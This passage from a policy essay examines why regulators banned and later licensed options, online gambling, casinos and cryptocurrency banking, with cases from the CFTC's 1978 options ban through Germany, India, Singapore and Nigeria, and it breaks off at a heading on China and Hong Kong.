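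Licensing may have made the fraud worse. GAO judged that the trade seemed to have grown dramatically only after the agency signalled that it would regulate options instead of banning them. Registered firms could now present themselves as regulated. The prospect of a licence seems to have attracted more harmful firms, whereas the worked example in the previous section assumes a fixed number. GAO had the benefit of hindsight, and volatile coffee prices would have drawn speculators anyway. But by 1978 the CFTC's commissioners and staff widely agreed that a temporary ban in 1975 or 1976 would have done little harm, since they believed that few firms were selling options then. Kleiman's account of tipping points implies that such a ban would also have been easier to enforce.

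Options took up 10.5 per cent of the CFTC's staff time in the 1977 fiscal year and a third of its enforcement division's hours. In July 1977 the chairman, William Bagley, said the agency was almost a year behind in auditing brokers. It had also put off or dropped many investigations into fraud and manipulation because it had only 26 professional investigators nationwide.

### The ban

On 25 January 1978 Bagley admitted publicly that the CFTC had been unable to regulate London options, and the commissioners voted unanimously to propose suspending the trade. The suspension, which took effect on 1 June, covered London options and most of the options that metal dealers sold directly to the public, but not those that businesses bought for their own commercial purposes. According to Time, the agency was investigating 30 of the roughly 40 firms in the market when it announced the ban.

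The ban made a breach much easier to prove. Under licensing, an investigator had to find out whether a dealer had bought an option in London and kept the customer's money separate. Glaeser and Shleifer's model represents this extra cost of telling a cheat from an honest firm as K. Under the ban, the investigator generally had to show only that the dealer had sold an option to a member of the public.

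The ban still had to be enforced in court. Ronald Stone, a customer, sued two firms for selling him gold and silver options in breach of the ban, but the judge dismissed the suit because Congress had given private customers no right to enforce it (Aspen (1980), in *Stone v. Saxon & Windsor Group Ltd*). In 1978, however, Congress had let states sue under federal commodities law, partly to ease the burden on the CFTC.

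Some of the trade may also have moved to substitutes. Industry witnesses told the CFTC before the ban that the crooks had already gone on to other schemes. In January 1979 the agency barred new firms from the leverage contract business, another way of speculating on gold and silver. The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that option sellers had moved into leverage contracts.

### Fraud or incapacity

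The CFTC's stated reason for the ban was fraud, and its chronology of the 1970s still attributes the ban to "pervasive fraud". It is an inference that the agency banned options because it couldn't supervise them, but its own papers support this. In August 1977, months before the newspapers filled with stories about Lloyd Carr, CFTC lawyers drafted an announcement of a ban, which the agency never published. They wrote that trying to enforce the rules had "seriously drained its resources" and that the effort was out of proportion to any benefit the public got from options. Bagley's complaints in July 1977 had accompanied a budget request, but the lawyers were proposing that the agency do less.

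GAO published its audit on 17 May 1978, two weeks before the ban began. The auditors, who had no reason to excuse the CFTC, described it as understaffed and overextended, but they also blamed its management. The commissioners had taken on the scandal-ridden options trade without asking whether they had the staff for it, and for most of fiscal 1977 they had planned the agency's work a month at a time. *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (Staats 1978), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by the head of GAO, gave a staff separation rate of 35.8 per cent in fiscal 1977, compared with 23.5 per cent across the government. When Bagley announced a task force on options, the other commissioners objected that he had no right to set priorities alone.

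The CFTC was therefore partly responsible for the weakness. Although it was short of investigators, it had filed briefs in court to defend its exclusive authority over options. State officials told GAO that this had made it pointless for them to prosecute dealers, so the CFTC had helped to keep thousands of outside investigators off these cases.

Incapacity can't be the whole explanation, because some better-equipped enforcers also wanted a ban. The New York attorney general's office had favoured one for two years, and its witness knew of almost no customers who had made significant money from options. A Nebraska official saw no legitimate purpose in selling them to the public. The CFTC also had its survival to think about, and a ban made it look tough. Its legal authority was due to expire on 30 September 1978, and Senator Thomas Eagleton had told Bagley that the agency was climbing "the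 hit parade for ineptitude and inefficiency".

Fraud explains why the CFTC had to act, but the agency's weakness best explains why it chose a ban over more prosecutions, and why the ban had the terms it did. In the *Futures Trading Act of 1978*, Congress forbade the option sales until the CFTC had documented to the agriculture committees "its ability to regulate successfully such transactions", sent them its proposed rules, and waited thirty days of a congressional session. If Congress had thought options worthless, it would have had no reason to make the ban depend on the agency's ability to regulate them. A Senate report quoted in Aspen expressed the hope that the ban would give the CFTC "time to get its house in order".

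### The pilot programme

The CFTC had been planning a trial of options on American exchanges since 1976. In July 1977 its staff estimated that a trial with only two exchange options, alongside continued sales of foreign ones, would take nearly 154 staff-years in fiscal 1979, about three times the staff time already devoted to options. GAO advised the agency to postpone the trial until it could supervise futures properly.

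In September 1981 the CFTC adopted rules for a three-year pilot. According to the CFTC's chronology of the 1980s, the pilot at first allowed only exchange-traded options on futures contracts. An exchange had to get CFTC approval for each option, and sellers had to register. The agency could withdraw approval if the exchange broke the rules or, under its *Suspension or revocation of designation as a contract market*, if traders seldom used the option for anything but speculation.

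In August 1982 the CFTC gave its first approvals, allowing four exchanges one option each, on sugar, gold (at two exchanges) and Treasury bonds. It had loosened its plan since a 1977 draft of the rules, which would have let only one exchange trade options on each commodity. The draft also required the underlying future to have averaged at least 1,000 trades a week over the previous year, to keep options from disrupting a thin market. Lower had complained that such tight limits would prevent the trial from showing how options could be useful.

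Exchanges could supervise options because most of the problems with London options couldn't easily happen on an exchange. Trading took place openly in one room and left records, so the CFTC could see the volume. A clearing house guaranteed the contracts, so a buyer no longer had to rely on a telephone salesman to have bought the option. The exchange could fine or expel a member, and risked losing its approval if it didn't. The CFTC now had to watch ten or so exchanges, each a chokepoint, instead of hundreds of salespeople. It also intended to make the exchanges collect the data it needed.

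The exchanges were not supervising well in 1978. Staats testified that the Chicago Board of Trade, one of the largest, took action in only about 4 per cent of its disciplinary cases, and that CFTC staff had accused it of making "a mockery of self-regulation". The pilot relied on better self-regulation, some of it from the National Futures Association, a new industry organisation that the CFTC registered two weeks after adopting the pilot. Over the next few years the association took over the work of registering brokers and salespeople. The CFTC itself grew little, at least at first, from 474 staff in 1978 to 482 in 1979 by its own figures. It was able to supervise options in 1982, after being unable to in 1978, mainly because it allowed only a form of the trade that others could watch for it.

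The SEC had also imposed a moratorium in the market for options on shares, which it lifted in 1980 after the exchanges and brokers proposed new rules (Financial History, 2023).

In April 1986 the CFTC declared the pilot a success and permanently allowed the options. The Senate agriculture committee had said in 1978 that such pilots might become permanent whatever their results. Even under supervision, a member of a New York exchange's clearing house defaulted on gold options in March 1985, affecting the funds of 100 customers, and the CFTC then tightened its surveillance and deposit procedures.

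Foreign options, which had caused the scandal, were the last to become legal again. The CFTC signed an agreement with the SEC and the British government in 1986 to help each other enforce their rules, adopted rules for selling foreign options in 1987, and approved the first of them in July 1988, for exchanges in Singapore, Sydney and Montreal. The ban lasted longest where the agency's legal reach was weakest, which is further evidence that the CFTC banned options partly because it could not supervise them.

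### The 1936 ban on agricultural options

The older ban on farm options also began with failed attempts at control, though not by a federal agency. From the 1860s, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade bought and sold grain options, which they called "privileges". The exchange's directors alternately banned and allowed them, and members mostly ignored the rules. Illinois outlawed privileges in 1874 with little effect, partly because nobody could find a legal definition that separated them from ordinary futures. Congress tried a prohibitive tax in 1921, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1926.

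In July 1933 the price of wheat fell by 27.5 cents a bushel in two days, after rising from 45 cents to $1.17 since January. Many people blamed privileges, as options were then called, and Congress banned them in 1936. *Federal Regulation of Agricultural Trade Options* (Sackheim, 1999) attributes the ban to pervasive fraud. But by Lower's account of the hearings, nobody presented data on abuses or analysed how privileges affected prices, and the Agriculture Department's witness reported only that the grain exchanges supported a ban. A 1934 study by the department had found that privilege traders tended to steady prices by trading against the trend.

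The exchanges had failed to control privileges and then backed the ban, so an inability to supervise may have been part of the reason for it. But no federal agency claimed then, as the CFTC did in 1978, that it had tried and failed to supervise the trade. Congress set no condition for lifting the ban, so no official had to revisit it, and it lasted nearly half a century.

Congress lifted the ban on farm options in a law that President Reagan signed in January 1983. The CFTC has attributed this to the success of the pilot programme, but it had approved the first pilot options only four months earlier, so lawmakers had few results to judge. They may have relied more on the pilot's design. Farm options began trading on exchanges after the CFTC approved the first of them in October 1984.

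Options sold to farmers and grain businesses off exchanges stayed illegal until 1998, when the CFTC allowed them in another three-year pilot. Sellers had to register as a new class of merchant, and any exercised option had to end in delivery of the actual crop. A study by the agency's economists, *Policy Alternatives Relating to Agricultural Trade Options and Other Agricultural Risk-Shifting Contracts*, traced the risk of fraud in such options mainly to sellers overseen by neither the government nor a self-regulating body.

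### Single-stock futures

A single-stock future is a contract to buy or sell one company's shares at a later date. In the early 1980s the SEC claimed authority over these contracts because they were close substitutes for shares, and the CFTC claimed it because they were futures. The agencies' chairmen settled the dispute in December 1981 with the Shad-Johnson Accord. The CFTC got futures on broad stock indexes, and neither agency got futures on single stocks or narrow indexes. Congress banned those in a law signed in 1983. The ban resolved a dispute over jurisdiction, and it would probably have happened even if both agencies had had all the staff they wanted.

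In December 1997 the SEC vetoed futures on the Dow Jones transport and utility indexes because it considered the indexes too narrow. According to the CFTC's chronology, this was the only time the SEC used its veto power, and a court later overturned the decision.

By 2000 London's futures exchange was preparing to offer futures on the shares of individual companies, including American ones. That September the SEC and the CFTC agreed on a plan to regulate such futures jointly, and in December Congress lifted the ban on them. Foreign competition put pressure on lawmakers, and American exchanges cited it in their lobbying. But Congress could act only once the two agencies had agreed how to share the market, so competition probably affected mainly the timing.

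The business that lawmakers feared losing turned out to be small. Two American exchanges opened to trade single-stock futures in November 2002. One closed within about two years, and the other, OneChicago, closed in 2020. Investors could already get much the same exposure from options on shares. Low deposits are usually one of the attractions of futures, but Congress had required deposits on these to be at least as high as those on comparable options.

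### Election contracts

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if a stated event happens. In 2023 the CFTC refused to let Kalshi, an exchange under its supervision, list contracts on party control of Congress. In May 2024 it proposed a general rule against contracts on elections, sports and awards. Its chairman, Rostin Behnam, argued that election contracts would take the agency far beyond its mandate and expertise and turn it into an election cop.

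Behnam's argument was more about standards and knowledge than staff numbers. If someone moved the price of an election contract by planting a false story about a candidate, investigators trained on grain and bond markets would have to decide what counted as manipulation in a political campaign. But he also argued that betting on elections degraded them, and an official who believed that would want a ban no matter how capable the agency was.

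The courts never had to decide whether the CFTC could police elections. In September 2024 a federal judge overturned the 2023 refusal, ruling that Congress had let the agency block contracts involving gaming or unlawful activity and that an election is neither. An appeals court declined to stop the trading, so Kalshi's customers could bet on that November's elections. Under new leadership, the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025 and withdrew the proposed rule in early 2026. By then the main legal fight had moved to sports contracts and state gambling laws.

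The 1978 options ban ended after the CFTC found a way to have options supervised. Its attempt to ban election contracts ended because it lost in court and its leadership changed, but the problem Behnam described remained.

### Binary options in Europe

A binary option is a bet on whether a price will be above a certain level at a certain time, often only minutes away. If a winning stake of €100 returns €180 and a losing one returns nothing, a customer who is right half the time loses €10 a bet on average. The firm usually takes the other side of the bet, so it profits when the customer loses.

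Under EU law, a financial firm licensed in one member state can sell its services in all of them. Many binary options firms were licensed in Cyprus and telephoned customers across the continent. Regulators in other countries received the complaints but couldn't revoke the licences. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, spent several years issuing warnings and guidance and pressing for stricter supervision, and concluded that these had not solved the problem. In July 2018 it barred firms from selling binary options to retail customers. It could impose bans for only three months at a time, so it renewed this one until mid-2019, when most national regulators had their own bans. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made its ban permanent in April 2019 and later banned the sale of crypto derivatives to retail customers.

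The American and European bans both followed a failure to supervise sellers across a border. The American agency lacked staff and reliable information, while the European regulators lacked authority over firms licensed in another country. A ban helped the European regulators because one in Paris or Berlin no longer had to persuade its Cypriot counterpart that a particular firm had misled its customers. It did much less about sellers with no licence anywhere.

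Unlike the CFTC, the European regulators offered no pilot and set no conditions for lifting their permanent bans. They objected to the product as well as its sellers, because a short-term bet with a built-in loss would be a bad purchase even from an honest firm, so better supervision probably would not have persuaded them to allow it.

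## Gambling: bans on online play and casinos, and the move to licences

The trouble that European regulators had with Cypriot binary options firms is common in online gambling. A casino website can take bets in a country where it has no office, staff or bank account, so the agency that polices a ban often has nobody to prosecute. Germany responded by licensing games it had banned. India had the same complaint about foreign sites, but instead banned games it had once planned to let the industry supervise.

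### Germany's treaty ban

Germany's sixteen states make most of its gambling law and coordinate it by treaty. The treaty in force from 2012 banned gambling on the internet except for lotteries and sports betting. In the official notes to the next treaty, published by Bremen's parliament, the Bremische Bürgerschaft, the states admit that the ban worked badly. Online casinos and slot machine sites earned €1.29 billion in 2016, €1.76 billion in 2017 and €1 billion in 2018, after paying out winnings. Most illegal sites operated from abroad, where German officials could do little to enforce the law. State authorities ordered them to stop and courts upheld the orders, but the companies carried on.

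Germany's authorities lacked the legal reach to enforce the ban, and they made things worse by dividing the work among sixteen offices, which had to consult each other before acting. Doubts about the law don't explain the poor enforcement, since the country's highest administrative court upheld the ban in 2017. A considerable number of illegal operators had established themselves anyway, as an official conceded in a speech published by the transparency site FragDenStaat.

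The ban may have started to work better shortly before the states gave it up. Estimated online casino revenue fell by more than 40 per cent in 2018, and according to the notes, officials had more success getting payment firms to drop illegal casinos after the court's ruling in October 2017. Illegal casinos are not audited, so the fall could also come from changes in how officials estimated their revenue.

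The new treaty took effect on 1 July 2021. It allows any number of firms to apply for licences for online slot machines and poker, and lets each state run or license online table games such as roulette. The states wanted legal games that were attractive enough to draw players away from illegal sites, but less dangerous. A licensed slot machine may take at most €1 a spin, and a spin must last at least five seconds on average, so a player can stake at most about €720 an hour. After an hour the player must take a five-minute break. Players normally cannot deposit more than €1,000 a month across all licensed sites, and a central file stops them from playing on two sites at once.

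Schleswig-Holstein had licensed online slots and poker since 2012, and a paper of its parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, contains a proposal to end the total ban and choose applicants on quality, with no cap on their number. An inspector who plays 500 spins on a licensed site and wins less than the advertised odds imply can't prove that the result wasn't bad luck. Schleswig-Holstein therefore required operators to record every game on a server that the supervisor could read and the operator could not alter. Licensing thus gave officials information that they could not have got by banning foreign sites. The 2021 treaty extended the requirement to the whole country.

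The states also set up a single authority in Saxony-Anhalt to license online operators and pursue illegal ones. It publishes a "white list" of licensed firms, so a bank or advertising agency can assume that a casino missing from the list is illegal. The authority can order payment firms to stop handling an illegal casino's money. The treaty also let it order internet companies to block sites when direct action against the operator would fail, but in 2025 the highest administrative court ruled that this power did not cover ordinary access providers.

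The states already had reason to expect that operators would apply, because of what had happened in sports betting. The 2012 treaty capped the number of bookmakers, and court rulings prevented the states from awarding the licences. For years the authorities mostly left unlicensed bookmakers alone if they kept to the main rules. After the states removed the cap in January 2020, firms with the great majority of the market soon applied or announced that they would, and others left Germany. Evidently, many firms that had operated without a licence would accept one on tolerable terms. The worked example of 100 firms omits this possibility because it assumes that every sound firm obeys a ban.

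The states said they made the change because players were moving to foreign sites, and this explanation is consistent with the record. They wrote in the notes that they could still have justified keeping the ban, so no court forced the change. The old treaty expired on 30 June 2021, so they had to decide something by then. They borrowed the idea of a central authority from other European countries, but they did not complain of losing business to those countries.

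Tax revenue may have mattered more than officials acknowledged in the notes. European courts do not accept raising revenue as a justification for restricting gambling, so officials had good reason to leave it out of their stated aims. A new federal tax of 5.3 per cent on slot and poker stakes took effect on the same day as the treaty.

### The American payments law

American prosecutors also struggled to reach gambling operators abroad in the 1990s. In 1998 they charged the owners of several Caribbean betting sites under a 1961 law against taking sports bets by wire. Jay Cohen, who ran a site in Antigua, returned to the United States to fight the case and went to prison, while his partners stayed in Antigua. Congress responded with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, in which it found traditional law enforcement "often inadequate" against gambling that crosses borders.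 The Act forbids gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and requires American payment companies to block them.

Payment blocking works best for cards. When a customer types a card number into a betting site, the site's bank sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank. The request includes a four-digit code for the type of business, which is 7995 for betting, and a signal that the customer is not present. The customer's bank can program its computers to decline any request that has both, without anyone there needing to know the casino's name.

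The system relies on the casino's bank, often in another country, entering the right code. In April 2011 prosecutors in New York charged the founders of PokerStars and two other poker companies with fraud. According to the indictment, they had disguised players' payments as purchases of things like jewellery and golf balls from hundreds of invented online shops, and had invested $10 million in a small Utah bank that agreed to process the payments. PokerStars paid $731 million the next year to settle a related civil case without admitting wrongdoing.

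Cheques and bank transfers have no code for the type of business being paid. So the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, which wrote the rules for banks, mainly asked each bank to check its own business customers. But a casino in Antigua need not be a customer of any American bank. A player can also send money to an electronic wallet and from there to the casino, and cryptocurrency avoids the banks at the point of payment.

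Banks also had trouble telling which bets were illegal. The Act relied on existing federal and state law to define unlawful gambling, and the industry and the Justice Department read that law differently. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve declined to draw up a list of illegal operators. The Act protects a bank that blocks a legal payment in the reasonable belief that it was illegal, so the safest policy was to refuse every payment coded as gambling. When New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, banks declined many players' cards. Germany's white list handles this better because a bank only needs to know who has a licence.

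The law also changed who supplied the market. PartyGaming, a poker company listed on the London Stock Exchange, stopped taking American players within weeks, and the privately owned PokerStars took over much of the business. As with the brewers under Prohibition, the companies with the most to lose from breaking the law left the market first.

Congress has never repealed the 2006 Act, but the Justice Department changed its reading of the underlying 1961 law. New York and Illinois had asked the department whether they could sell lottery tickets online, and in 2011 it answered that the 1961 law covered only sports betting. By the end of 2013, Delaware, Nevada and New Jersey had licensed online poker or casino games within their borders. The states' interest in revenue opened the way to licences, whereas foreign pressure had not. Antigua won a case against the United States at the World Trade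 Organization, which in 2007 allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year, but Congress left the law as it was.

### India's ban on money games

For decades Indian courts treated games of skill differently from games of chance. State laws could forbid roulette, but companies offering rummy or fantasy cricket for money argued that their games required skill and so were legal. Officials had no agreed standard for judging how much skill each game involved. In 2023 the central government tried to have industry bodies approve games and vouch for operators. According to Vixio's *Shock Indian Government Bill Bans Online Real-Money Gaming*, the government withdrew this plan late that year amid the industry's indifference to the requirements.

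India's Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act in August 2025, and the president signed it on the 22nd. The Act bans any online game played for money, whether the outcome depends on chance, skill or both. It also bars banks and payment companies from handling the money and allows prison terms of up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India*. An official can now identify a forbidden game by asking whether players stake money to win money, which is much easier than judging how far rummy depends on skill.

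The government justified the law by blaming money games for addiction, ruined families, fraud and money laundering. It also complained that operators based abroad bypassed Indian law, undermined the states' rules and were hard to pursue across borders. The Bill's long title, reproduced in Indian Employees' *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Bill, 2025* (2025), singles out games that operate "across State borders or from foreign jurisdictions". The law also covers services run from outside India, according to the text in TaxGuru's *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (2025).

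The Act hit domestic companies hardest, because the Indian police could reach them, and several large ones stopped their money games within days. Vixio reports that the domestic industry had been helping officials disrupt foreign operators and illegal advertising in the preceding months. The Act therefore shut down the firms that were easiest to supervise, and it probably depends on blocking payments and websites to affect the others.

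Weak enforcement was not the only motive for the ban. Vixio notes that the government had begun to cite national security as a leading reason. Tax revenue was a reason not to ban, since the government had been charging 28 per cent on money games. The tax also burdened companies. Somani and Kothari, in *Supreme Court on Online Gaming*, argue that a court ruling treating real-money games like wagering leaves the industry with tax debts large enough to threaten its survival.

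India built a regulator after passing the ban. Rules in force since 1 May 2026 set up an Online Gaming Authority, which separates forbidden money games from permitted e-sports and social games and registers some of the permitted ones, according to a paper from the government's press office, the PIB. The authority therefore still has to judge some cases, such as a "social" game that sells tokens players can exchange elsewhere for cash.

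Gaming companies challenged the Act in three High Courts, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court took over all the cases. In May 2026, in a related dispute, it upheld state bans in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, and in October it refused to reconsider (*India Supreme Court Rejects Junglee Review Pleas On Gaming Bans*, 2026). The judges held that a state's power over public order can cover social and economic disturbances as well as riots (Shrivastava, *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To*, 2026).

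That ruling does not decide whether the national Act stands, which the Court agreed in August to consider together with petitions seeking tighter control of betting apps (Mitic (2026), in *Supreme Court Reviews India Online Gaming Law Cases*). The companies lost their argument that states could not ban skill games. But India's constitution gives the states power over both gambling and public order, so a broad reading of that power might help the argument that Parliament had no right to pass a national ban.

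### Brazil reverses a licence

Brazil's licensed online betting market opened in January 2025. In 2026 President Lula's government banned betting by a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect before Congress votes on it. The operators' association asked the Supreme Federal Court to suspend the ban. At a public hearing in November, government ministries defended the ban against companies and football clubs that wanted to keep the regulated market (Mazza, 2026, *Brazil betting sector makes case for regulated market at Supreme Court hearing*). A month earlier, the betting company Stake had become the first licensed operator to win a court order letting it resume business (Mazza, 2026, *Stake wins legal right to resume Brazil operations by 25 October*).

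Brazil had a licensing system, so the lack of one can't explain its ban. Withdrawing licences also creates a difficulty that Germany didn't face when it lifted its ban, because licensed companies have paid for permission and built businesses on it, and they can go to court to defend both.

### Singapore's casinos

Singapore refused to allow casinos for forty years on social grounds. It had no trouble enforcing this, because nobody can hide a casino hotel. In 2002 Lee Hsien Loong, then chairing a committee on economic strategy, rejected a casino proposal because it would encourage addiction and attract loan sharks and organised crime, and because the harm to public attitudes would be hard to prevent.

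Three years later Lee, by then prime minister, announced two casinos. In his statement to Parliament, *Proposal to Develop Integrated Resorts* (2005), Lee gave competition as a central reason. Singapore's share of Asia-Pacific tourism had fallen from 8 per cent in 1998 to 6 per cent in 2002, and the average visitor stayed three days, down from about four in 1991. Lee listed what rival cities were building, including Hong Kong's Disneyland, and noted that Hong Kong and Thailand were considering casinos. He warned that if Singapore turned the investors away, the best projects would probably go elsewhere in the region and Singapore would have to catch up later. The NZ Herald reported that Macau had 17 casinos and had received twice as many visitors as Singapore in 2004.

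Singapore is the clearest case of regulatory competition among these countries because its lawmakers cited figures for the lost business at the time. But competition alone had not been enough before. The government turned down a casino during a severe recession in 1985, and Khaw Boon Wan, the health minister, recalled rejecting the tourism board's periodic requests during his seven years as the trade ministry's top official (Khaw (2005), in *Speech by Minister for Health on the Integrated Resort*).

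Officials also now had in mind large resorts with hotels, theatres and convention halls, in which gambling would take up less than 3 per cent of the floor space at one site and less than 5 per cent at the other. In December 2004 the government invited outline bids without promising to accept any, and received 19. Lee said most ministers had been opposed at first, but their views shifted when they saw what investors would build. The cabinet was still not unanimous when it decided in April.

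Gambling that had moved abroad played a smaller part in the decision to allow casinos. Singaporeans already spent S$1.5 billion a year on gambling cruises and in foreign casinos, on top of S$6 billion on legal gambling at home, and they made more than four million trips abroad. Lee argued that the state could no longer shield them from casinos by banning them at home. The government expected Singaporeans to gamble up to S$1 billion a year in the new resorts, including some money they would otherwise have spent elsewhere.

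Singapore's government accepted that problem gambling would grow and designed the licences to limit it. Citizens and permanent residents had to pay S$100 a day or S$2,000 a year to enter, while foreign visitors entered free. People in financial distress could not enter, relatives could ask for a gambler to be excluded, and casinos could not lend to locals. Parliament passed a casino law in 2006, a dedicated regulator followed in 2008, and both casinos opened in 2010. The regulator had only two large buildings to watch, so its task was easier than Germany's.

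Singapore banned online gambling in 2014 and later exempted only its existing lottery and racing operators. The cabinet had allowed casinos in 2005 because they would bring hotels and tourists, but that argument did not apply to foreign gambling websites.

### American sports betting

In 1992 Congress passed the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, which prohibited most states from licensing or authorising sports betting. It exempted states that already allowed some form of it, mainly Nevada. The Justice Department and the sports leagues could sue a state that broke the prohibition, but the law did not make betting on sport a federal crime. Supporters, including the senator and former basketball player Bill Bradley, wanted to protect the integrity of sport and keep young people from gambling. None of the four enforcement limits was the reason for the law.

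New Jersey wanted sports betting for its declining casinos and racetracks. It legalised it in 2012, and the sports leagues sued and won. In 2014 the state repealed its own prohibitions, but only for casinos and racetracks, and lost again in the lower courts. The Supreme Court ruled in New Jersey's favour in May 2018, in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*.

Under the American constitution, Congress may regulate people directly but may not give orders to state legislatures. The 1992 Act barred states from passing certain laws, so the Court struck it down. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Congress could still regulate sports betting directly. If Congress had passed an ordinary federal ban on taking bets in 1992, this argument would not have applied. The judges did not consider whether the ban had failed, how much Americans bet illegally or what New Jersey was losing to Nevada.

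States could compete for betting only after the Court had removed the federal law. Licences then spread quickly. Delaware and New Jersey opened legal betting within weeks, and more than thirty other states followed. Competition and tax revenue help to explain that spread. New Yorkers were crossing the George Washington Bridge to place bets on their phones in New Jersey, and lawmakers in Albany complained about the lost tax until New York began mobile betting in January 2022.

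## Crypto: bans on trading and banking, and their reversal

American officials could not reach foreign casinos, so they tried to stop them by giving orders to banks. Several central banks have done the same with cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin is a digital token whose owners are listed on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so people can send it without a bank's approval. But most people buy their tokens from an exchange, a company that swaps them for ordinary money and needs a bank account to receive it.

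A central bank usually supervises the country's banks already and can fine or close them, so it can cut off every exchange in the country from banking by sending the banks a letter. To supervise the exchanges, it would probably need a new law. It would also need staff who could check that an exchange held the tokens it owed its customers, and help from the foreign countries where many exchanges have their offices. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, points out in *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* that exchanges can check who customers are when money moves into or out of crypto, but that no single intermediary is responsible for transfers on the blockchain itself. A banking ban also misses some trades, because when a buyer pays a seller by ordinary bank transfer and receives tokens in return, the bank sees only one person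 paying another.

### India's order and the Supreme Court

On 6 April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), gave banks and payment companies three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies. It didn't forbid Indians to own or trade them, but exchanges could no longer take deposits in rupees. Zebpay, one of the largest, closed its Indian exchange that September. Others survived by matching buyers with sellers, whom the buyers paid directly.

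An industry group, the Internet and Mobile Association of India, challenged the order, and the Supreme Court struck it down on 4 March 2020. The judges accepted that the RBI had the power to act, and could do so before any harm occurred, but found the order disproportionate. Under the proportionality test, a court asks whether a measure has a proper aim and is suited to it, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the gain justifies the damage to people's rights. The exchanges had lost the banking access that kept them in business, but the RBI could not show that any bank it supervised had suffered from serving them, and it had not seriously considered milder measures. The government was also undecided, and its committees had drafted two bills with opposite aims.

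This test requires evidence of harm, which is hard to collect for an agency that bans something because it can't see what is going on. The RBI did not argue that it was unable to supervise crypto, though, and it disliked private currencies enough that it would probably have issued the same order with a larger staff.

India has not replaced the order with a full licensing system. The government drafted a bill in 2019 with prison terms of up to ten years for dealing in crypto, but never introduced it. It began taxing gains at 30 per cent in April 2022, and in March 2023 it brought exchanges under the money-laundering law, which required them to register and report suspicious transactions. Indian officials held to their views after losing in court. CoinDesk's *Blanket Crypto Bans Won’t Work, IMF and FSB Warn in Joint Paper* (2023) lists India among the countries still asking international bodies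 to recommend stronger prohibitions or to deal with the threat to monetary policy in poorer economies.

### Nigeria's change of mind

On 5 February 2021, the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) ordered the country's banks to identify customers who dealt in cryptocurrency or ran exchanges and to close their accounts (*Letter to All Deposit Money Banks*, 2021). Critics included a former vice-president, Atiku Abubakar. Two days after the order, the CBN published a defence, which TheCable's *No going back on cryptocurrencies, CBN fires back at critics* prints in full. It argued first that "unregulated and unlicensed entities" issued cryptocurrencies. It added that users valued concealment, which suited money launderers and tax evaders, and that small investors could lose heavily when prices swung.

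The CBN's complaint that the issuers had no licence is odd, because the CBN itself issues licences. In the same statement, it listed the licence categories it had created for mobile money operators, payment terminal companies and others, and took credit for the growth that followed. It knew how to license new kinds of payment firm but had not tried to do so with crypto.

The CBN also maintained that the ban was not new, because it had already forbidden banks to deal in cryptocurrencies in January 2017. This was only partly right. The 2017 circular barred banks from using or holding virtual currencies themselves, but it let them keep exchanges as customers if the exchanges had proper systems for identifying people and monitoring transactions. The CBN therefore relied on banks to supervise exchanges until 2021, when it prohibited banks from serving them at all. The American options regulator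 had also replaced supervision with a ban in 1978, but the CBN published no comparable evidence that supervision had failed.

The order also hindered another agency that was preparing to supervise crypto. In September 2020, Nigeria's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had declared that crypto assets came under its authority unless proven otherwise. After the CBN's letter, the SEC's *Press Release On Cryptocurrencies* denied that the two policies conflicted. But the SEC postponed its planned trial scheme for crypto firms without a Nigerian bank account, which after the letter meant practically all of them. It published rules for the industry in May 2022 but started the trial scheme only in June 2024, when firms could have accounts again.

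The CBN reversed its order on 22 December 2023. It said it had acted in 2021 because of money-laundering risks and "the absence of regulations and consumer protection measures", but that "current trends globally" had since shown a need to regulate crypto firms. It pointed to three changes: the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, wanted countries to regulate these firms; a 2022 Nigerian law treated them as financial institutions; and the SEC had written its rules. Banks could now open accounts for SEC-licensed crypto firms but still could not hold or trade crypto themselves.

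These are the reasons one would expect from an agency that had banned crypto because it lacked rules and now had them. The CBN did not mention losing business to other countries, though its phrase about global trends might suggest regulatory competition. The outside pressure was for tighter supervision, since the FATF had put Nigeria on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls in February 2023. In its later *Key Milestones*, the CBN justified the change by citing the influence of virtual assets, which had grown while banks were barred from handling them, and the danger that unchecked activity posed to the monetary system.

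Two months after the reversal, as the currency fell, Nigerian authorities detained two executives of Binance, the world's largest exchange, which had no Nigerian licence. Olayemi Cardoso, the CBN's governor, complained that $26 billion had passed through Binance in Nigeria in a year from people officials could not adequately identify. The CBN had kept exchanges out of the banks for three years and was no better able to monitor crypto trading than before.

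Nigeria's agencies then had to settle who would supervise what. A 2025 law recognised virtual assets as securities, and according to Mondaq's *How Virtual Assets Service Providers (VASPs) Can Obtain Licenses in Nigeria*, this ended the uncertainty by putting the SEC in charge. But in mid-2026 President Bola Tinubu signed an order to harmonise oversight, which his office admitted had become "fragmented". Salami (2026), in *Nigeria's New Digital Economy Rules Leave Gaps in Crypto Regulation*, judged that gaps remained. In August the SEC admitted three more firms to its trial scheme (SEC Nigeria, 2026).

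In November 2026 the CBN began to license crypto firms itself. Its regulations cover assets that are not securities, mainly stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers promise a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. *CBN Gives Crypto Operators 180 Days To Get Licensed* (Anthony-Uko, 2026) describes six categories of permission, with separate licences for issuers of tokens tied to the naira and to foreign currencies. Existing firms have 180 days to apply. In the meantime they may continue at their current size if they register within 30 days, start reporting to the CBN within 60 and obey the money-laundering rules from the first day. The CBN will therefore receive months of data from firms before it has to decide which to license.

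### China and Hong Kong

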